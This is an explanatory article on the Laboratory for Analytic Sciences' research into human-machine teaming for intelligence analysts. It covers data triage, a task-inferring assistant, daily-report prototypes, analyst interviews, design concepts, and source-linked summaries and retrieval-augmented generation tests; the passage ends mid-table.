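# The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences' research on human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis

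## The laboratory and its early work on finding relevant data, 2013 to 2020

The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences (LAS) is a research centre on the campus of North Carolina State University (NC State) in Raleigh, where government staff, academics and companies develop tools and methods for intelligence analysts. It is funded by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and other signals for the US government. The agency and the university announced the laboratory in August 2013 with a grant of $60.75 million, three times larger than any research award the university had won before, according to Anchorage Daily News' *NSA establishes $60 million data analytics lab at NC State* (2013). In 2019 the laboratory had about 40 government staff and 12 university staff, and it worked with 27 faculty members at eight universities and with seven companies. NC State's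 *Information Network*, an undated feature, reports about 50 federal workers, 30 faculty members at nine universities and some 40 projects a year. That is a lot of projects for a group of this size, which may partly explain why so many of the public results are prototypes and small studies.

The announcement came later than planned. Datanami (2013), citing a local newspaper, reported that a university administrator emailed colleagues on June 6, 2013, just as Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance began to appear, to say that everyone "thought it best" to wait. The chancellor, Randy Woodson, told the same newspaper that the university would take no part in the agency's operational intelligence work. Only people with a government security clearance may enter the laboratory itself, but NC State said at the founding that faculty members would do some of the fundamental research in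 their own unclassified labs. The public record of the laboratory's work comes from this unclassified research.

Amstat News' *NC State Statistics Department Helps Land $60 Million NSA Grant* (2014) lists three original research aims for the laboratory: to understand the analytic workflow, to develop a science of analytics, and to improve the analyst's experience where technology meets tradecraft, the working methods of the profession. Academics and government staff define the goals and methods together, the principal investigator Alyson Wilson explained in NC State's *Sci and Spy*. Ordinary government contracts instead give each partner a set objective.

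### The analyst's problem, and some terms

An intelligence analyst answers questions for officials and commanders using material the government has collected or can find in public. Paul Jones and S. Lynch of the laboratory, with the social scientist Kathleen Vogel, described the difficulty in *Machine Learning* (2019), an issue of the NSA's technical journal, The Next Wave. Analysts face a "deluge" of information in many formats, often work in teams, and follow several lines of analysis at once, while most of their tools can handle a problem in only one dimension. A false statement in a report can shape a decision about sanctions or a military operation. Analysts must also cite their sources, so a tool that gives a correct answer without supporting evidence still leaves them with most of the work.

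*Human-machine teaming* means dividing such a task between a person and a software system, with the person able to direct and check the system. Ordinary search software already does some of this, but researchers usually mean something more active. For example, *Human-Machine Teaming*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes machines that learn from expert users, recommend suitable analytics and explain their behaviour when needed.

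Analysts and machines can divide the work at different points. *Content triage*, which the laboratory called data triage in 2019, means deciding which items in a large collection an analyst should look at first, or at all. In *sensemaking*, which follows triage but overlaps with it in practice, the analyst gathers scattered information and fits it into an explanation that others can test. The University of Maryland's *Human-Agent Teaming on Intelligence Tasks* describes analysts picking key facts out of many documents and assembling them into coherent models of reality, which gets harder when a whole team has to share one model.

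For either job, the analyst needs to know when to trust the machine's output. *Explainability* is how well a system lets its user see what an output is based on and why the system produced it. *Trust calibration* is how closely a person's reliance on a tool matches its reliability on the task at hand. According to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*, people who trust a system too much leave it alone for too long, while those who trust it too little spend so much time supervising it that their other tasks suffer.

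A researcher can count two kinds of calibration error, accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one. Suppose a tool marks 100 documents as relevant to an analyst's question, and 80 of them are. Four analysts review the same 100 documents.

| Analyst | Documents accepted | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 20 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
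| Distrusts the tool | 40 | 4 (20%) | 44 (55%) |
| Accepts 80 at random | 80 | 16 (80%) | 16 (20%) |
| Checks the doubtful ones | 80 | 4 (20%) | 4 (5%) |

The last two analysts accept the same number of documents, which exactly matches the tool's 80% reliability, but the one who chooses at random accepts four times as many wrong outputs. Both could give the same answer to a survey question such as "how far do you trust this tool?" To distinguish them, a researcher needs cases with known answers and a record of what each analyst did with them. The table still leaves out every relevant document that the tool failed to mark, because the analyst never had a chance to accept or reject it. This third kind of loss may be the worst for triage.

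Researchers did not yet know how best to combine people and software in this work. *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, the National Academies' 2019 research agenda for intelligence analysis, predicted that existing social science would help but that human analysts would also face new kinds of difficulty.

### Watching teams and analysts at work

The laboratory's first lessons about cooperation came from intelligence staff and academics working together. At an early meeting, the intelligence staff politely held back to learn how things were done before they spoke. They did not explain this, and the academics suspected that someone was monitoring them and would report on them. NC State reported that the solution was for each side to explain what it was doing and why.

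People from different disciplines also had trouble understanding each other. In *Do You Read Me?*, Barnhill described engineers, computer scientists and statisticians who each used their own vocabulary, and teams that were growing frustrated. The laboratory set up a Collaboration Group under Jessica Jameson, a professor of communication. Its members ran team meetings, recorded the teams' decisions, and studied the teams as they worked with them. From 2014, researchers including Vogel and Beverly Tyler, a professor of management, used this method, called participant observation, in which the researcher joins the activity under study. They also conducted surveys and interviews over several years and sorted their meeting notes into themes.

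They compared what they saw with six conditions for collaboration that R. H. Pherson and J. McIntyre had proposed in 2009, and found support for all six. University of Maryland's *Intelligence Study IDs Key Factors For Government, Academia, Industry Collaboration* sets them out:

- mutual benefit from being in the team;
- enough trust that members will admit what they do not know;
- a common vocabulary and agreed rules of engagement;
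- quick and easy contact between members;
- incentives, such as time saved or a better career;
- a sense that the team matters to each member's own professional goals, and that each member matters to the team.

Tyler added that members who would not leave their usual routines could delay a whole team. The findings are plausible, and the group had unusually good access. But its members were helping the teams they were assessing, the laboratory supported the work, and the list of six conditions existed before the study began. Observation and interviews can show what people believe helped them, but not that a team without one of the six conditions would have produced worse research.

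In a later paper, Vogel and Tyler used interviews, reports and journal articles to compare the laboratory with four other intelligence programmes that brought in outside partners. They found all five valuable but none an ideal model. According to NC State's *Study* (2019), hybrid organizations of this type were especially vulnerable to budget cuts, and the broader their mix of disciplines, the less likely they were to survive. Vogel and Tyler stressed the importance of high-level support, long-term commitment, internal ways of judging research progress, and open communication with the intelligence organizations the research was meant to serve. Such communication matters directly for analysts' tools, because a research team that loses touch with its users can keep improving a prototype that nobody needs.

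Joann Keyton and Grant Harned, communication scholars who worked with LAS partners, studied the work of analysis rather than the laboratory's teams. They had 131 people in 43 small teams search the web and agree on a third-party political candidate. The NC State (2016) symposium slides list 6,437 searches (about 150 per team), 13,026 web addresses, about 62 hours of active browsing, transcripts of the discussions, draft and final reports, and each team's confidence in its choice. The slides describe a way of linking these kinds of data but report no findings on what led to better judgments.

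Mark Wilson, a psychologist at NC State, surveyed working analysts using WestWolf, a quick survey-and-feedback system. A poster summary in the National Academy of Sciences' *5th Annual Intelligence Community Academic Research Symposium* (2019) reports that workflow and performance data on 398 analysts show distinct subgroups. The summary does not describe the subgroups or how much they differed. If the subgroups are real, a tool built for a single type of analyst will suit some analysts and hinder others.

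### The 2019 programme and three ways to order a pile

By 2019 the laboratory had five areas of work: human-machine collaboration, machine learning integrity, analytic rigor, data exploration and triage, and the development of tradecraft and technology. Its machine learning researchers studied the integrity, performance and interpretability of models. For an analyst, these concern whether something has corrupted the model or its data, how often the model is right on the analyst's own material, and whether the analyst can see why it gave a particular answer. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, since a model can score well on a test set and still fail on data from a new source, and a readable explanation does not protect against bad training data. One product of the work was a free software library that programmers use to write tests for the data that flow through an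 analysis.

The 2019 programme distinguished three approaches to triage. In *query-based search*, the analyst types words and the system returns the documents that contain them. *Attribute-based prioritization* ranks items by known features such as source, date or place, using rules that people have chosen. *Quantitative models* compute a score for each item, typically from patterns in items that people have already judged.

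An invented example shows the differences. An analyst wants to know whether a shipping firm, Orvane, is smuggling drone engines through a certain port. The analyst has six documents to read, four of which would help.

| Document | Trusted source? | Age | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. News story that names Orvane and "engines" | No | 1 day | Yes |
| B. Port manifest: Orvane, "farm machinery parts" | Yes | 3 months | Yes |
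| C. Port official's email about staff holidays | Yes | Today | No |
| D. Forum post about "motors", with a nickname for the firm | No | 2 days | Yes |
| E. Brochure for Orvane's boat engines | No | 1 year | No |
| F. Crane operator's complaint about unloading at night, no names | No | 2 weeks | Yes |

A search for "Orvane" and "engines" returns E, which repeats both words on every page, and then A. It misses B, which gives a false description of the cargo, as well as D and F, which never mention the firm. The analyst gets one useful document and may not suspect there are others.

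A rule could give a document two points if it comes from a trusted source and one point if it is less than a week old, with ties going to the newer document. The order would then change to C, B, A, D, F, E. The manifest rises to second place, although it doesn't contain the word "engines". The holiday email comes first because the rule doesn't score what a document is about, but the analyst can see exactly why it ranks there and change the rule.

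A model trained on the analyst's earlier smuggling cases might rank the documents B, D, A, C, E, F. The first three are all useful. The crane operator's complaint comes last because nothing in the earlier cases resembled it, so an analyst who stops after three documents will never learn that it exists. This comparison favors the model because it was trained on good examples of the same kind of crime. On a new kind of question, the model could lose its advantage over the search box, which would work no better or worse than before.

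IDA, a US defence research institute, describes triage as a shift from finding what the analyst knows exists to discovering what the analyst did not know about. Search works well for finding known items but is poor at discovering unknown ones. A model may be better at discovery, but only to the extent that the unknown item resembles the data it was trained on.

The laboratory had a working prototype of the model-based kind, Social Sifter, which its developers presented at the 2019 symposium. It was meant to reduce a mass of social media data to a small network of accounts that might be driving a foreign influence campaign. It combined several models, which the team trained on public data from known campaigns. One model represented each account's activity as a series of ones and zeros, for active or silent, and separated the account's steady habits from its day-to-day variation and from the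 average user's pattern. These habits could suggest that an account was a bot or that several people were working together. A second model classified text. A third used features of the account and its place in the network of reposts, such as how many others repeated it. An analyst could then watch the resulting network change over time on a web page. The summary in the National Academy of Sciences programme includes no accuracy figures and no trial with analysts. Because the models were trained on known campaigns, they might miss one that behaves in a new way.

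### A digital assistant that watches the work

All three approaches require the analyst to state an interest, as a query, a rule or a set of judged examples. Jones, Lynch and Vogel wanted software that could infer the interest from what the analyst was already doing. Their article in The Next Wave describes a digital assistant and is the fullest public account of the laboratory's early machine learning work.

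The team first had to record how people work. One program, for Apple computers, logged the applications and documents a user opened and took screenshots. Another logged web browsing in more detail. The researchers trained models on these records to predict the user's next step, but the predictions went wrong because people switch between tasks. For example, a user might open a document about one country's elections between two about another country's port. So the team added a small journaling window in which users could say which task they were on. It appeared when someone scrolled down a page, which proved a good sign that the page mattered. To give people a reason to use the window, the team also had it remind them of their other tasks and show who else was working on the same tasks.

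The assistant then had to attach the right task label to each document as the user opened it. The team represented the work as a graph, a network of points and links, with one layer each for users, tasks and documents. Links joined colleagues, related tasks, documents on similar topics, and items that people had used close together in time. The program took many short walks along the links and noted which points turned up near one another. A simple neural network, Skipgram, turned each point into a vector, a list of numbers, chosen to make the observed neighbours as probable as possible. This meant maximizing the product of P(*c* | *v*) over all pairs of a point *v* and a neighbour *c* on a walk. Researchers had developed the method for words, on the principle that the words around a word reveal its meaning. To label a new document, the assistant measured the distance from its vector to each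 task's vector and ranked the closest tasks first.

The researchers then added combined points, such as "this user on this task" and "this user on this task in this period", because the documents a task needs change as the work progresses. This improved the results considerably.

According to the article, operational analysts under pressure were poor subjects for testing an error-prone prototype, so most of the test data came from stand-ins. Ten political science graduate students used the tools for a semester in an international security course, with assignments that resembled analytic work. A computer science class provided a second set of data, and a small group of intelligence analysts at the laboratory provided a third. The researchers hid some of the task labels and checked how well the system recovered them. They judged the accuracy good enough for a real system even when users had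 labelled only 10% of their workflow data.

That result is encouraging, but it only measures whether software can file documents as their users would. Finding the document that changes an assessment is a different task. The result also comes from few people, and only a handful of them were analysts.

On top of this, the team built a dashboard that grouped recent documents by task, newest first, and learned from users accepting or rejecting its labels. The more ambitious recommendations were still only planned. In the article's example, an analyst creates a task called "2017 Civil Unrest Brazil", and a mature version of the assistant fills a folder with earlier reports and suggests colleagues who should have access. Later versions might also prepare database queries. The same records would yield statistics on users, tasks and documents that could help managers allocate resources, though some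 of the people being observed might not see this as a benefit. The team expected the dashboard to save analysts time and was still working to measure how much.

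## How analysts work: interviews and interface designs from 2021

The 2019 digital assistant tried to infer one person's interests from their screen. In 2022 the laboratory began hosting the Summer Conference on Applied Data Science (SCADS), an annual eight-week workshop on the NC State campus where researchers work on a larger version of the same idea. Roughly 40 professors, students, company staff and government researchers attended the first, according to the guest editor of *Selected Papers from the 2022 Summer Conference on Applied Data Science (SCADS)*. The 2026 conference, which turned to AI agents, had 27 participants, NC State reported.

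Each conference works on a multi-year "Grand Challenge". The first was the *tailored daily report*, or TLDR. It was modeled on the President's Daily Brief, a concise summary of national security information that a large team writes every day for a very small audience. The organizers wondered whether AI could write a similar brief for every analyst. Bo Light recounts the challenge's history in The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025).

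### A daily report for one reader

To produce such a report, a system must first do triage. Suppose, for example, that 5,000 new items reach an analyst's databases overnight. Even 50-word summaries of them all would total 250,000 words. If the system picks out 40 items of 1,000 words each, summaries of that length cut the reading from 40,000 words to 2,000, or about ten minutes. The system also needs a model of what the analyst is working on, because someone following drone parts needs different items from a colleague following an election, and an analyst's needs change with the task. Triage mistakes also affect the summaries, since even a perfect summary of the wrong item is useless and an item dropped in triage is never summarized.

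The idea of the report kept changing. In 2023 the researchers considered an automatic email, a web page that updates itself, and an audio report that reminds analysts of the previous day's work. They recognized that most analysts work in teams, so an overview of the team's work may help more than a fully personal report. By 2024 the TLDR could also be a search engine, a memory aid, a task tracker or a chatbot. Light concedes that a cynic might see a defined tool turning into "a disparate collection of possibilities", but argues that a tailored tool must let analysts see data in whatever way suits them. That defence is reasonable, but progress is hard to judge when there is no longer one product to finish.

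The 43 researchers at the 2024 conference produced 35 papers for its technical report. More than half of the researchers worked on summarization in some form. Those who worked on recommender systems, which choose items for a user, mostly turned from building new models to evaluating them. One project used simulated users because feedback from real ones is scarce. In another, tiny mouse movements correlated well with the mental demands of a task, which might eventually let a system detect when its user is overloaded.

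Six projects demonstrated prototypes. OpenTLDR, which the laboratory spent a year developing, lets researchers plug in different components and evaluate each one alone or within a whole system. MIND-SBERT found and summarized articles in a public Microsoft news collection, and SummShaper adjusted its summaries to the user's behaviour. Three working analysts each spent a week with the project teams. A few researchers with security clearances then stayed for a ninth week to apply the results to existing government systems. Light reports that they succeeded in every area of the conference, but many of the details are classified. The public account has no figures for time saved or important items found, so the 2024 results are best read as promising components and prototypes.

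### Sixteen analysts describe their work

A system that models an analyst's work needs a good description of that work. At the first conference, Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023) set out to provide part of that description in *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*. They started by collecting 143 papers, of which they judged 82 most relevant. Many papers described processes, such as the steps an analyst goes through in sensemaking. Few described the information itself or how it moves between people, and little of the research on information involved real analysts. The team ran out of time to review about 55 papers before the conference ended, so the gap may be smaller than it looked.

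The researchers decided to ask analysts how information reaches them and where it goes next. They tested their questions in six pilot interviews, mostly with people who had worked alongside analysts. Three of these people played an analyst and made up details where necessary. The researchers found that drawing helped, so in the final interview guide they asked analysts to put themselves at the centre of a diagram and sketch what came in and what went out.

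The team planned 8 to 10 interviews but conducted 16, with 14 in the seventh week of the conference and two in the eighth. The participants had worked as analysts for between 6 months and 26 years, in fields including signals, languages, cyber intelligence, and maps and imagery. Each interview lasted about an hour. The team made no audio or video recordings, so one researcher asked the questions while another took notes, and the two cleaned up the notes straight afterwards. The team then did one round of *open coding*, which means labelling passages by topic without a preset list of labels. Two people coded each interview, one who had attended it and one who had not, so that the interviewer's impressions alone would not determine the labels.

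The interviews showed that analysts' work starts in different ways. Some take the day's tasks from emails and formal requests. Others get "hair on fire" visits from a colleague with an urgent request, which change their priorities for the whole day. A report compiled at 6 a.m. would suit the first group but could be out of date by 10 a.m. for the second. To serve both, a tool would have to update its selection whenever the task changed, which would require some way to give it information about conversations at an analyst's desk.

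Finished reports often fail to reach the people who want them. Bureaucracy and secondary checks can delay both formal reports and the tweet-like summaries called Squawks. Many reports then "die" in a database because nobody notifies interested readers or because those readers miss the notification. Making sure the right people knew often took a phone call. This may be the best argument for a daily-report tool, since it would only have to match existing reports with people who already want them. But analysts also said repeatedly that they had too much to read, so the tool has to be selective rather than just send more notifications.

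Analysts also get news from people they know, by phone and across cubicle walls. The community is small enough that many analysts know what others are interested in, and they call each other when something changes or to explain parts of a new report. An analyst without the right contacts can miss this news, so a daily report could help, perhaps newcomers most of all. These conversations leave little trace in a database, so a system that learns only from the documents people open will have an incomplete record of their interests. A list of links is also less useful than a colleague who can explain which paragraph matters.

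Many analysts insisted that they worked alone and had their own methods. The researchers kept hearing a saying at the conference: "If you speak to one analyst, you have spoken to one analyst." But the interviews showed that analysts relied heavily on informal talk and shared some patterns in how they began and ended their days. Mark Wilson's survey also suggests something between one standard analyst and thousands of unique ones. Block and colleagues concluded that the TLDR must adapt to many ways of working and support informal conversation. Developers should therefore be careful about simply asking analysts what they want, because an analyst who thinks of the job as solitary may ask for a tool that removes the conversations the job depends on.

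Block and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They had finished only one round of coding and had not yet merged their labels into a common scheme. They reported things that came up in at least one interview, mostly without counting how many analysts mentioned them. They did not study the whole organization around the analysts, and they warn that their participants may not represent the intelligence community. Everyone they interviewed worked at the laboratory or attended SCADS, so they are probably more interested in new tools than the average analyst.

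By contrast, earlier studies often used stand-ins with no professional experience of intelligence analysis, as the laboratory did when it tested its digital assistant largely on students. Students can show that a screen is confusing, but they have never had to get a report to its readers, so they can't show that reports sit unread in a database. Sixteen analysts are enough to show that these problems exist, but not how common they are or which one a tool should address first.

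### What the design students drew

Design students at NC State were studying analysts' work in 2021, before the first conference. The College of Design's *Using Design Thinking to Investigate the Potential of Knowledge Graphs* (2021) describes how master's students worked with the laboratory to investigate whether a *knowledge graph* could support analysts. A knowledge graph links things such as people, places and events, much as the digital assistant's graph linked users, tasks and documents.

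More studio courses followed. The laboratory typically supplies a fictional scenario and a *persona*, an invented analyst with a particular job and set of problems. The students interview real analysts, sketch ideas, revise them with mentors from the laboratory, and finish with a detailed mock-up and often a video of the persona using it. The results are concepts. The students decided what an AI feature should show on screen but did not test whether software could produce that reliably or whether analysts would work better with it.

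*An interface for intelligence triaging and task advancement*, by one of three designers of the 2022 concept T-HEX, describes a design for a persona named Ron, a language analyst who has to find his place again at the start of the day and then switch to an urgent, unfamiliar subject. Tasks and reports appear as hexagons whose size, colour and position show their priority, and a plain text list is available for people who prefer one. A side panel shows what colleagues have found on the same task, so that Ron can compare notes without interrupting them. T-HEX predates the interviews by Block and colleagues but addresses two of the same problems, sudden changes of task and the need to know what others are doing. The designer considered it a success that the next year's students took up the persona and the design, but this shows interest in the idea rather than evidence that it would help an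 analyst like Ron.

In spring 2023 the students turned to people who work with recorded speech. According to NC State College of Design's *Mission Possible* (2026), automatic speech recognition, which turns recordings into text, had opened up new ways to search but had also added tasks and scattered the work across several systems. The college's *How can A.I. Transform Voice Language Analysis?* lists three personas: a scanner who looks for relevant recordings, a translator, and a quality controller who checks summaries, translations and the reports that cite them.

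The portfolio page *LAS Partnership* describes an interface that Sasa Crkvenjas and Adam Noel designed for the quality controller. The interface estimates how long a recording will take to check, using past work, audio quality and the amount of jargon. The team, not the AI, sets each recording's priority, because the designers thought analysts should keep control of that decision. The quality controller selects important passages while reading, and the software drafts a summary from them, so the person who has read the transcript chooses the evidence. The real material is classified, so the students used the Nixon White House tapes instead. They also had no existing software to refer to, which gave them creative freedom but no way to compare their design with what analysts already use.

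### One analyst's task, step by step

Another studio, led by Helen Armstrong, a professor of graphic and experience design, worked on tools for target digital network analysts. These analysts have to understand how data moves across the global internet and use many specialized tools to study it, according to NC State College of Design's *MGXD Students Partner with Intelligence Analysts to Reimagine How We Track Data*. The college's *Sight Unseen, Students Design UX for Intelligence Analysts* follows four personas through the scenario, a fictional drone bombing of a coffee shop in the city of Macondo on April 10, 2019.

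RedFlag, by Aimsley McDaniel, Sophia Milligan and Leighann Vinesett, is for Josh, a junior analyst who has trouble seeing what is missing from his data. He wants to know the drone's flight path.

| Step | What RedFlag does | What Josh does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warns that data from the drone's radio tag is corrupted | Reopens the database, sees 100 bad rows and starts cleaning |
| 2 | Identifies the unreadable text as hexadecimal code and offers a translation | Accepts it |
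| 3 | Marks every duplicate | Limits the selection to identical rows, then accepts |
| 4 | Highlights three empty rows for removal | Removes them, checks the cleaned data and repeats his search |
| 5 | Notices "Makondo" in his next search, for street camera footage | Corrects the spelling |
| 6 | Shows that footage is missing for April 6 to 11 | Makes sure that his own agency's collection is not at fault |
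| 7 | Suggests searching commercial cameras or maintenance reports | Chooses maintenance reports, which will be quicker |

The spelling mistake in step 5 matters because it could have returned results from outside the region and broken the rules on what Josh may search. Step 6 is the most valuable because an analyst may take an empty result from an ordinary search to mean that nothing happened. RedFlag shows Josh the gap and leaves him to work out its cause.

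However, the scenario is an easy test of the software. Josh corrects it only once, over the duplicates, and every other suggestion turns out well. A harder test would include a plausible but wrong translation. Step 4 might also be a mistake in a real investigation, since an empty row can be evidence that the tag stopped transmitting.

The other three concepts divide the work differently. DataTrace lets Susie, on her first day, ask for data in ordinary language. It then summarizes her work for her mentor and points out what she has not covered. Planchart, one of its designers, argued that existing systems do too little to connect the movement of data with the analyst's workflow. ComplAI warns Michele, an experienced analyst, that her search may break data protection law. She books an appointment with a lawyer but then accepts the software's supposedly risk-free rewording and carries on without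 waiting for the lawyer's opinion, which looks like over-reliance.

Spine, designed for the team leader Miguel, handles uncertainty better. It marks unusual searches by his team as outliers, without classifying them as errors, violations or good ideas. Miguel finds that one of Josh's searches is clever and produced promising results. He finds that one of Michele's is too broad and later discusses it with her in person.

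By 2026 the students were working on *tiered reporting*, the preparation of different versions of the same intelligence for readers with different clearances, expertise and needs. For example, a full report might quote a phone call in which a named colonel orders drone engines, while a version for an ally might say only that the army is buying drone engines. This wording protects the source, but it also makes one officer's order look like army policy. An analyst who sees only the finished text could easily miss the change.

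In *Designing the Future of Intelligence*, Armstrong asks how an interface can flag such changes, keep analysts actively involved as more of the process is automated, and honestly show what the AI can and cannot do. Her students proposed four concepts, ARC, Merlin, LogIQ and Infinity Canvas, but Armstrong notes that the interfaces "don't exist yet".

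## Summaries that analysts can check, 2024 and 2025

Much of the laboratory's work on automatic summaries has concerned *provenance*, the record of which source each statement came from, because readers can catch errors by checking a summary against its source. If a report turns a colonel's order into army policy, for example, a reader who has the original phone call alongside can spot the change at once. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where did you get that?* that analysts can report nothing without provenance. Language models make it harder to keep because they write new sentences without recording where the content came from. They also sometimes produce *unsupported statements*, often called hallucinations, which the sources do not back up.

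### Linking sentences to sources

At the 2023 summer conference, B and colleagues tried to trace each sentence in finished summaries back to its source. They compared two methods. One used a model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The other used an *embedding* model, which turns each sentence into a vector, and picked the source sentences whose vectors were closest. Three analysts judged a small sample of the results and rated the embedding matches better.

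The team also compared two ways of writing a summary. In one, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents freely. In the other, a program called occams first extracted the most important sentences, and GPT-3.5 only rewrote them as a readable paragraph. The rewritten extracts covered about as much of the important content and were easier to trace in all three test collections. Analysts found full support for 58.9% of the rewritten sentences on disasters, and for at least 74% on news and cyber threats. Part of this advantage comes from the shorter list of possible sources, which is useful to an analyst in itself. A news extract had about five sentences, and the analysts saw the three best candidates, so a random choice of three would have included any given sentence 60% of the time.

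SumSifter, a 2024 prototype, instead has the model cite its sources as it writes. Harrison, Evans and colleagues, in *SummShaper*, describe how it works:

1. The program divides the document into chunks and puts a number on every sentence.
2. A prompt tells the language model to write a summary and cite the numbers of the sentences it used.
3. The analyst sees the summary on the left, with the numbers as links, and the full document on the right.
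4. Clicking a number scrolls the document to that sentence and draws a line across the screen from the summary to the source.

An ordinary web citation opens a page, which the reader must then search for the relevant passage. SumSifter removes that search, but the model can cite the wrong passage. An analyst who clicks the link can quickly discover the mistake.

Five analysts tried SumSifter over about a week. Each received five summaries, and the researchers had planted two false statements in each of three summaries. One claimed that SCADS would develop an AI "capable of predicting geopolitical events with 90% accuracy". Another said that researchers had to publish in a special SCADS journal. There were 30 chances to catch a planted statement, six for each analyst. The analysts did so "in many instances", but Harrison and colleagues give no detection rate. Some analysts may also have noticed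 errors without mentioning them, since the written feedback ranged from 11 to 769 words.

The analysts liked being able to compare a sentence with its source, but one found the links distracting and suggested hiding them until needed. Another had trouble telling which of several sources supported which part of a sentence. An analyst also worried that the summary left out a lot of information. Links can't help much with omissions, because they only connect sentences already in the summary to their sources.

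The study had no version without links, so it can't show whether the links helped. Someone who knows SCADS, for example, might doubt the 90% claim without checking anything. The study also didn't measure trust calibration, since it reports no count of either kind of error. Harrison and colleagues seem justified in calling the results preliminary and concluding that source links are a suitable way to study how people detect such errors.

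Discussions with analysts then led to SummShaper, which lets analysts change a summary as well as check it. The analyst highlights some text and chooses an action from a menu like a word processor's formatting toolbar, for example to simplify the text or turn it into bullet points. The software then sends the selected text to a language model with a prepared prompt. Analysts can change the summary of one document or a combined summary of several, and can save their own prompts. In one example, an analyst reading a machine translation selects a doubtful passage, and the software drafts an email that asks an expert to review it and includes the source details.

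This suits the varied working habits that Block and colleagues found in their interviews. It also means the model writes new text at every step, and each rewrite could introduce another unsupported statement. SummShaper remained a design prototype, and its developers left its evaluation to future studies.

### Searching before writing

SumSifter starts with a document that someone has already chosen. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) first searches a collection for relevant passages, then has a language model write an answer from them. As with the daily report, the answer will probably leave out whatever the search misses.

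The laboratory tested search methods for RAG with NSA researchers, IDA, PNNL and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Their article in the 2025 issue of The Next Wave compares three:

- *BM25* scores passages by how well their words match the words of the query.
- *Exact nearest neighbour* (ENN) turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages closest in meaning.
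- *SPLADE* matches words, but first adds related terms to both the query and the passages.

In the earlier smuggling example, BM25 would miss the forum post about "motors". ENN might find it because its meaning is close to the query's, and SPLADE might find it by adding "motor" to the query. All three would probably have trouble finding the crane operator's complaint.

The team used data from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a public evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. The collection held almost 11 million web pages, cut into about 113.5 million overlapping passages of ten sentences each. There were 120 questions, such as "dog age by teeth". For each question and search method, GPT-4o wrote an answer from the top 20 passages. NIST supplied no model answers, so the team used GPT-4o and a second language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to pick the better of two answers.

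Both judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first, so the team showed each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times. If the ENN answer always came first, a judge that always chose the first answer would give ENN 120 wins. Under the team's rule, that judge would produce 120 ties.

| Comparison | GPT-4o as judge | Mixtral 8x7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
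| ENN against BM25 | ENN 56, BM25 22, ties 42 | ENN 56, BM25 25, ties 39 |
| SPLADE against ENN | SPLADE 37, ENN 29, ties 54 | SPLADE 46, ENN 27, ties 47 |
| BM25's order against the same passages shuffled | BM25's order 31, shuffled 28, ties 61 | BM25's order 34, shuffled 36, ties 50 |

ENN clearly beat BM25, but SPLADE's lead over ENN is less certain. The Next Wave reports that this lead was statistically significant with Mixtral as judge (p = 0.01) but not with GPT-4o (p = 0.06). A simple sign test on the 66 questions where GPT-4o picked a winner gives a p of about 0.39, so this lead could easily be chance. The results with shuffled passages suggest that the choice of the 20 passages given to the model matters more than their order. Many ties may come from a judge changing its verdict when the order changed, rather than from two equally good answers.

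GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair it judged, so a bias towards its own style would not obviously favour either search method, and Mixtral also preferred ENN to BM25. But a model may miss the kinds of error it tends to make. A preference for one answer also doesn't show that the sources support its statements.

NIST's relevance scores for the laboratory's TREC entries allowed a more detailed comparison of their *precision* (the share of retrieved passages that are relevant) and *recall* (the share of relevant passages retrieved). SPLADE followed by a second model that reordered the results had the best median precision and recall over the top 100 passages. ENN with the same kind of reordering did better within the top 5 and top 20. ENN might therefore suit a system that writes from 20 passages, while SPLADE might suit an analyst worried about missing relevant passages. Breaking a question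 into smaller ones did not improve the ranking, but it helped slightly in the full RAG system, possibly because undivided questions returned more passages that repeated each other.

NIST had not yet released many of its scores for the written answers when the article appeared. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B are also old models, so the 2024 win counts may not hold for current models, which might make better use of weaker search results.

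### Two RAG prototypes

The same team built two prototypes to test RAG on analysts' tasks. One assigns security classifications to government documents line by line. It splits a document into small units of information, searches the classification rules for guidance on each unit, and prompts a language model to explain its reasoning and cite the rules it used. The search combines BM25 keyword matching with a search by meaning.

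The citations let a reviewer check a decision against the actual rule. The written reasoning is weaker evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such explanations give reasons why an answer is correct, but don't necessarily describe how the model arrived at it.

The other prototype answers questions about a large set of documents with a single search. It worked well for specific facts, such as the departure time of a flight to Denver. It had trouble listing every product mentioned in the collection, because the search could miss some references and the model might not have room for all the relevant documents at once. If the model reads the documents in batches, it may miss indirect connections, which analysts often need. For example, if one batch connects person A to person B and another connects B to person C,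 the model may never connect A to C.

The team published no accuracy figures for either prototype but drew lessons from building them. Poor search results could spoil the whole classification process, and the model sometimes produced badly formatted output that later steps could not use. Including examples in the prompt and setting rules for when the model should stop writing helped considerably.

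### Marking what the source does not support

RAG does not necessarily reduce unsupported statements, so the team also worked on detecting them. One approach, still at an early stage, was to look for patterns of activity inside the model that accompany errors. The more developed approach was to compare the finished summary with its sources.

The software first extracts *assertions* from both texts. It identifies names of things such as people and organizations, and the relationships between them, so that a long sentence becomes several short claims. It can then compare the claims in two ways. In the question method, a model writes a question about a claim in one text and tries to answer it from the other. If the answers agree, so do the texts on that point. The embedding method turns each assertion into a vector and measures the angle between vectors by *cosine similarity*:

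cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but the calculation is the same.

The prototype display highlights direct matches in green, similar assertions in purple and assertions it cannot attribute in yellow. The example below shows how it might treat SumSifter's planted sentence about geopolitical events, using invented source assertions, similarity scores and cut-offs (0.9 for a match and 0.7 for similar).

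| Assertion in the summary | Closest assertion in the source | Similarity | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
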